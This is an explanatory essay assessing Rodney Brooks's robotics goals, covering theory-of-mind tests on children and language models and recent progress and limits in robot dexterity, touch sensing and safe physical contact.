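
The fourth goal, social understanding, is about working out what other people believe, want and intend, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. Brooks illustrates it with the false-belief task:

1. A child watches a person see that Box A contains a toy elephant and Box B is empty.
2. The person leaves the room.
3. The experimenter moves the elephant to Box B while the child watches.
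4. The experimenter asks the child where the person will look for the elephant on coming back.

The right answer is Box A. To give it, the child has to set aside what they know about the elephant and reason from what the other person believes. Three-year-olds usually say Box B.

Most children pass false-belief tests by the age of four or five. In 2001 Wellman, Cross and Watson combined 178 studies and found that children go from mostly failing to mostly passing shortly before they turn four. Brooks doesn't say at what age children pass, but his only worked example of an eight-year-old's ability is something most children can do years earlier.

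Harder tasks, such as working out what one person thinks another believes, come closer to Brooks's eight-year-old goal. In a story that Perner and Wimmer used in 1985, John and Mary each find out separately that an ice-cream van has moved, and the child has to say where John thinks Mary has gone to buy an ice cream. Children start to manage this at about six or seven, or about a year earlier if the story is simpler.

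An eight-year-old is good at working out what one person thinks another believes, but is still learning to recognise a faux pas. Suppose a guest calls a vase ugly without knowing that the host made it. To recognise the faux pas, a child has to see that the guest didn't know and that the host will be hurt anyway. Baron-Cohen and colleagues found in 1999 that this ability develops between the ages of about seven and eleven.

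Brooks's description also goes beyond answering questions to include people seeing what a stranger is trying to do and helping by pointing and saying "over there". The elder care worker would need this sort of understanding to decide what to tell Rodney's children.

### Language models and false beliefs

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as a nine-year-old. Tomer Ullman replied the same month by making small changes to the stories. In one of Kosinski's tasks, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a character who hasn't looked inside believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate. This suggested that the model had learned how such stories usually go.

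The version Kosinski published in 2024 was much stricter. Each of its 40 tasks included versions in which the character knew the truth and versions with the contents or places swapped, and a model had to get every version right to pass the task. GPT-3.5's score fell to 20%, which supports Ullman's criticism of the earlier result. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of a six-year-old. Memorised stories don't explain GPT-4's result as easily, because a model that always gave the false-belief answer would fail every task.

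In 2023, Max van Duijn and colleagues made the comparison closest to Brooks's goal. They tested 11 language models and children aged seven to ten on tasks that included understanding beliefs about beliefs and remarks that people don't mean literally. The GPT models trained to follow instructions often did better than the children, while models trained only to predict text mostly failed. The researchers suggested that training a model to follow instructions rewards it for taking the other person into account.

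Faux pas tests were an apparent exception. James Strachan and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 did badly on them because it gave noncommittal answers about whether the speaker had known about the offence. When they asked which was more likely, it answered almost perfectly, so its failure came from caution rather than an inability to draw the inference.

### Acting on what others believe

A model could pass all of these tests and still fail to use what it had inferred. *SimpleToM*, a 2024 study by Yuling Gu and colleagues, tested this with very short stories. In one, a woman in a supermarket picks up a closed can of mouldy crisps and walks to the till. GPT-4o was nearly always right about whether the character in a story knew about the problem. But it correctly predicted what the character would do next only about half the time, roughly chance, and did far worse when asked whether the character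 had behaved reasonably. Its answers tended to treat characters as though they knew what the reader knew, which is close to the three-year-old's mistake with the boxes.

Reminding GPT-4o of its earlier answer about what the character knew greatly improved its predictions. So it could make the connection but often didn't unless prompted. That is a serious weakness in a home robot, because nobody will be there to remind it.

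In two studies from 2025, models had to act for themselves. Matthew Riemer and colleagues had them play repeated games such as rock-paper-scissors against partners with very simple habits. The models could often predict the partner's next move but then failed to choose the best reply. Jared Moore and colleagues asked people and the model o1-preview to persuade someone to choose a particular proposal by revealing the right facts. When this required finding out what the other person knew and wanted, people succeeded about 11 percentage points more often than o1-preview. When it required little of this, o1-preview did better than people, so poor planning can't explain its failures.

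The models in these studies are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may well do better. In a more recent test, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to answer 70% of the requests that didn't name Aria. This looks similar, since a helpful listener has to realise that someone wants help and then give it. But it is weaker evidence of a gap between knowing and acting, because Ma and colleagues compared the model's replies without separately asking it who each request was for. It may have made the wrong inference or been too cautious to reply.

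Language models reached the level of Brooks's eight-year-old on written questions about beliefs as early as 2023. His goal also includes using this understanding without being prompted, and the evidence that models do this is much weaker.

### What a six-year-old knows about people

In January 2018, six months before he published his 2018 list of goals, Brooks predicted that no robot before 2050 would have "any real idea about its own existence", or about the existence of humans in the way a six-year-old understands them. He labelled it "NIML" ("not in my lifetime"). The prediction was still open in mid-2026, when he reviewed his predictions in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

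This prediction is puzzling alongside the social goal, because an eight-year-old understands people at least as well as a six-year-old does. If the two concern the same ability, Brooks was asking researchers to work on something he thought no robot would achieve for at least 32 years. He may have been, since he set the goals as directions for research and gave them no dates.

But the goals are probably about what people would see a machine do over a long acquaintance, however it works inside. The prediction that a robot will have a "real idea" that people exist sounds more like a claim about what goes on inside the robot, as does his complaint that AlphaGo didn't know people exist. A robot could keep track of what everyone in a family believes, and use that knowledge tactfully for years, and Brooks could still say that it had no real idea that they exist.

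The prediction is a poor guide to when machines will meet the social goal. Brooks hasn't said what a robot would have to do to show that it has a real idea of people, so even in 2050 it may be hard to tell whether he was right.

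## Using the hands as well as a six-year-old

Brooks admits that few six-year-olds can play Chopin, but they can do many other things with their hands that were beyond any robot in 2018. His examples are hard for different reasons:

- **Judging a grasp before touching.** A child who sees a new object can usually tell whether to pick it up with one hand, two hands or both arms and the chest, or to leave it alone. The hand takes the right shape while it is still reaching.
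- **Soft things.** The child ties shoelaces, folds clothes, and dresses both themselves and their dolls.
- **Tools and fittings.** The child writes legibly, turns on taps and eats with chopsticks, even when the food is soft. With a little instruction, the child can also cut vegetables.
- **Things felt but not seen.** In his 2008 version of the list, Brooks included handling unknown objects in a pocket, or in a bag that the child can't see into.
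- **Safe contact.** The child can pick up a cat, a medium-sized dog or a baby brother, and stroke a grandparent's face.

Some of these skills are borderline for a six-year-old. Children typically learn to tie their shoelaces between about five and seven, and skill with chopsticks depends on whether the family uses them.

Brooks requires that both the place and the objects be new to the machine, which makes the goal much harder. By his account, no robot in 2018 could do any of these things under those conditions.

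### Why Brooks expects training on video to fail

In September 2025, Brooks argued that today's humanoid robots will not learn dexterity, however much money investors spend on training them. He mainly criticized Figure and Tesla, which planned to train their robots on videos of people doing chores. The companies hoped that learning from huge amounts of data would work for hands as it had for speech, images and text.

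Brooks replied that in all three cases engineers had shaped the data before the learning began. Speech software cuts sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits them into frequency bands. Image software arranges the camera's stream of numbers into a grid, and the network looks for the same patterns everywhere in it, so it recognises a cat wherever it appears in the image. Language models receive text as words and pieces of words, which they convert into lists of numbers that reflect how similar the words are. Much of this preparation grew out of telephones, cameras and writing, which people developed to send speech, pictures and language to someone in another place or time.

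People have never developed anything similar for touch. They have no established way to record a touch, send it to someone else and play it back.

Brooks thinks touch matters because human hands depend on it. He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with numb fingertips, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes about four times as long. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

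Brooks concludes that the companies are collecting the wrong data, because a video shows how fingers move but not what they feel. He also thinks the companies are wrong to have their systems learn a policy, which is a rule that picks the next movement directly from the current sensor readings. He suspects that people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

The argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. The woman with the match had relied on her fingertips all her life and had only just lost the feeling in them. As one reader of the essay objected, her case doesn't show that a machine that never had touch couldn't learn the same task from other information. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that this woman's dexterity is very different from other people's, and that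 nobody without touch could reach into a bag's inside pocket, tell the objects apart and pull out the right one.

That is a good answer for hidden objects, but it is less convincing for tasks in plain view, where a camera might make up for some of the missing touch.

### Fifteen chores without a sense of touch

The best evidence against Brooks comes from a challenge set by Benjie Holson, who works with him at Robust.AI. In September 2025, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* set out fifteen chores involving doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs. To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working by itself. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took.

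Holson chose chores that he thought would force robotics to advance. The robots he had seen had no sense of touch and no force sensing at the wrist, and he guessed that they were accurate only to within one to three centimetres. Brooks cited the chores in his essay as things any eight-year-old can do, so some may be too hard for a six-year-old.

Three months later, the company Physical Intelligence had done most of them. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company started with π0.6, its existing vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. It then trained the model further on each chore, using less than nine hours of data for most. Its robots washed a greasy pan, made a peanut butter sandwich, and turned a key in a lock. On average, they succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through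 a task.

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* puts the total at 11 of the 15 chores. In the interview, Holson says that the robots had no force sensing, although he had expected the key and peanut butter chores to need it. Cameras on the wrists, close to the fingers, seem to have been enough. When a robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the model can estimate the force from that.

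Wrist cameras are a serious problem for Brooks's argument. He may be right that learning needs well-prepared data, but a wrist camera captures some information about force in images, which engineers already know how to prepare.

The results offer less support for training on videos of people, because Physical Intelligence's data came mostly from people steering robots by remote control, which records movements the robot can make. The company also tried the same further training on an ordinary vision-language model without π0.6's earlier training on robots. That model never completed a chore and got only 9% of the way through on average. So nine hours of practice was enough only for a model already trained extensively on robots, much as a six-year-old learning to use a key has already spent years handling other things.

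The robots also left some of the hardest parts undone. Their grippers were too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and they needed a tool to peel an orange, which was against the rules. Holson had wanted the robot to take a keyring dropped into its hand, find the right key and turn it round without putting the keys down, but Physical Intelligence's robot picked up its key from a table.

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six. He still warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robots he saw fail. He says each step towards handling more variety seems to take about ten times as much data.

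### Six jobs in a row

A 52% success rate is impressive for a first attempt, but a robot that fails this often would be a frustrating helper. If it has six jobs to do in a morning and each independently has a 52% chance of success, the chance that all six go well is 0.52⁶, or about 2%. At 95% per job, the chance rises to about 74%. To get through 95% of mornings without a failure, the robot would need to succeed at each job just over 99% of the time.

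In practice, failures often happen together, since a problem like poor lighting can spoil several jobs at once. That would make a perfect morning more likely than 2%, but bad mornings would have more failures. A robot that notices its mistakes could also try again. With three independent tries at each job, the chance of finishing all six rises to about 50%. However, retrying only helps with jobs the robot can repeat, such as folding a sock, and not with catching an egg it has already dropped.

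The calculation leaves out speed. Six jobs that each take a person five minutes could take five hours at the slowest pace Holson allowed. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. They don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out. Speed matters more when someone is waiting for help with their shoes.

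It also leaves out new objects. The 52% comes from robots that had practised each chore, and the rate could be much lower with a lock or sock they had never seen.

### New objects and new homes

Rivière and Denain looked for transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data, and rarely found it. Physical Intelligence's robot used a key in a lockbox and in a door, but it was not shown opening other locks. It also oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks.

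Shoelaces are a similar case. Google DeepMind taught a robot to tie a bow in 2024. Rivière and Denain describe a ByteDance robot with a different skill, threading laces through eyelets. It succeeds 83% of the time and works at about a fifth of human speed. They found no demonstration of robots doing this kind of work on unfamiliar shoes.

Laundry is the main exception. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. The company reported success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. An earlier model, trained in about 104 homes, tidied bedrooms in other homes, though it often needed more than one try.

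Brooks's 2018 list includes folding clothes, on the condition that the robot can do it in a new home with new clothes. He said no robot could do any of the listed tasks this way, which was reasonable in 2018 but is no longer true of basic folding. The robots still fall short of a six-year-old in some ways. Someone has to button the shirts first, and a robot takes about twenty times as long as a person with an inside-out T-shirt.

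Laundry also suits current robots unusually well. Holson pointed out when he set his challenge that a robot can fold a towel by pinching and pulling, that errors of a centimetre or two do little harm, and that the camera can show whether the grip is good. Doing up a button or feeling for a coin in a pocket has none of these advantages.

### Robots and hands in late 2026

In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reported that a later model, π0.7, had folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade arms. Its training data included other tasks done with the industrial arms, but no folding. If this works widely, companies won't have to collect new demonstrations of every task for every robot.

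For now, training robots still takes many demonstrations. In October, Physical Intelligence announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that other companies could train and run its models on their own robots. Early examples include a wheel loader filling a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah and a robot that smooths the edges of parts used to build robots like it. The company with the second robot needed only four days of work with the new service. But the usual method is still to record demonstrations, train the model, watch it fail, and use the failures to decide what to record next, whereas a six-year-old doesn't need a new set of demonstrations for an unfamiliar zip.

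Commercial use is at an early stage too. Later that month, Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion for the company, which had no revenue yet.

Hands have improved as well. Kardoudi (2026), in *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery*, describes the OmniHand 3 Ultra, from the Chinese company Agilink. With guidance from a master embroiderer, it learned to split strands of silk, thread a needle and stitch. Few six-year-olds could do this, but skill at one craft is little evidence of whether the hand could open a lunchbox.

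Such hands are also hard to turn into products. *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* article saying that fitting everything into the size and shape of a human hand makes the result very fragile, very expensive or both. The article concludes that, for now, these hands are good only for research and demonstrations.

Some researchers are starting to build the tradition of working with touch data that Brooks said was missing. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues collected 100 hours of touch-rich data and trained a model that reacts to touch as it works. Part of their system compresses touch readings over time into a code, the kind of preparation Brooks described for speech and text. They report better results than earlier methods across 12 real-world tasks. This supports his view that touch helps and suggests that the tradition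 may not take long to start.

Robots are still far from using their hands as well as a six-year-old. *Scalable Tactile Sensing for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a September workshop at IROS, describes robotic touch as still far behind human touch in resolution, speed, robustness and surface coverage.

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson describes today's robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". He has set fifteen harder tasks, several of which cover what the first set left out. Catching an egg thrown from three feet away requires speed, and sorting five playing cards while holding them requires moving objects within the hand. Another task, opening a granola bar, came from his wife, who teaches preschool and says that children need help with snack packaging.

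Most of this evidence comes from companies' own videos. Brooks complained in January 2026 that when humanoid companies demonstrate object handling in person, a human operator always steers the robot. Public trials would help settle such doubts. According to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, organisers planned to show a range of humanoid challenges at a robotics conference in Santa Clara from 6 to 9 December 2026.

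### Touching people safely

Robots have made much less progress with the last group of Brooks's examples. Mistakes in these tasks are more dangerous than dropping a sock, because a robot that drops a baby or falls on a grandparent may cause a serious injury. A robot elder care worker would also have to support an adult's weight, which no six-year-old can do.

Brooks thinks walking humanoids are especially unsuitable. They stay upright by putting a lot of energy into their legs very quickly, and if they fall, the legs can hit whoever is nearby. He estimates that doubling a robot's height multiplies this energy by at least eight. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. Lighter robots are safer, but they are too weak to hold up an elderly person.

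This is an argument against legs more than against robot carers. Holson prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base for the same reason, and Brooks suggests that a specialised machine for lifting people could work alongside a human carer. Brooks has a commercial interest in this argument, since Robust.AI sells wheeled robots, but a heavy machine falling over is still dangerous.

In 2018, Brooks predicted that no robot before 2028 would physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In mid-2026, he declared this prediction correct 18 months early. He knew of no robot that could do even one of these tasks reliably.

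### Brooks's forecasts for robot hands

In 2018, Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030, and he hoped they would be by 2040. In 2025, he predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

The 2018 forecast would be too pessimistic if, before 2030, many unrelated businesses could buy hands with jointed fingers and use them for months on varied work, and too optimistic if nobody could do so by the end of 2040. An embroidery video would not show that the forecast was too pessimistic, because Brooks already knew of impressive laboratory hands when he made it. Better suction cups probably wouldn't either, because he treats them separately from hands with fingers, though he says they have improved a lot since 2018.

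If the 2025 forecast is right, the window in the 2018 forecast becomes much narrower. If robots' dexterity is still pathetic in 2036, dexterous hands could hardly be in general use before then, unless companies start selling excellent hands before anyone can control them well.

"Pathetic" is harder to test, especially because Brooks allows that dexterity could improve markedly and still deserve the word. His goal of matching a six-year-old's dexterity is a reasonable threshold, since a six-year-old's hands are human hands. The forecast would be wrong if, before 2036, customers had robots in ordinary homes that could tie the laces on unfamiliar shoes, fasten a child's coat and find the keys at the bottom of a bag, without anyone training them for that home or controlling them remotely.
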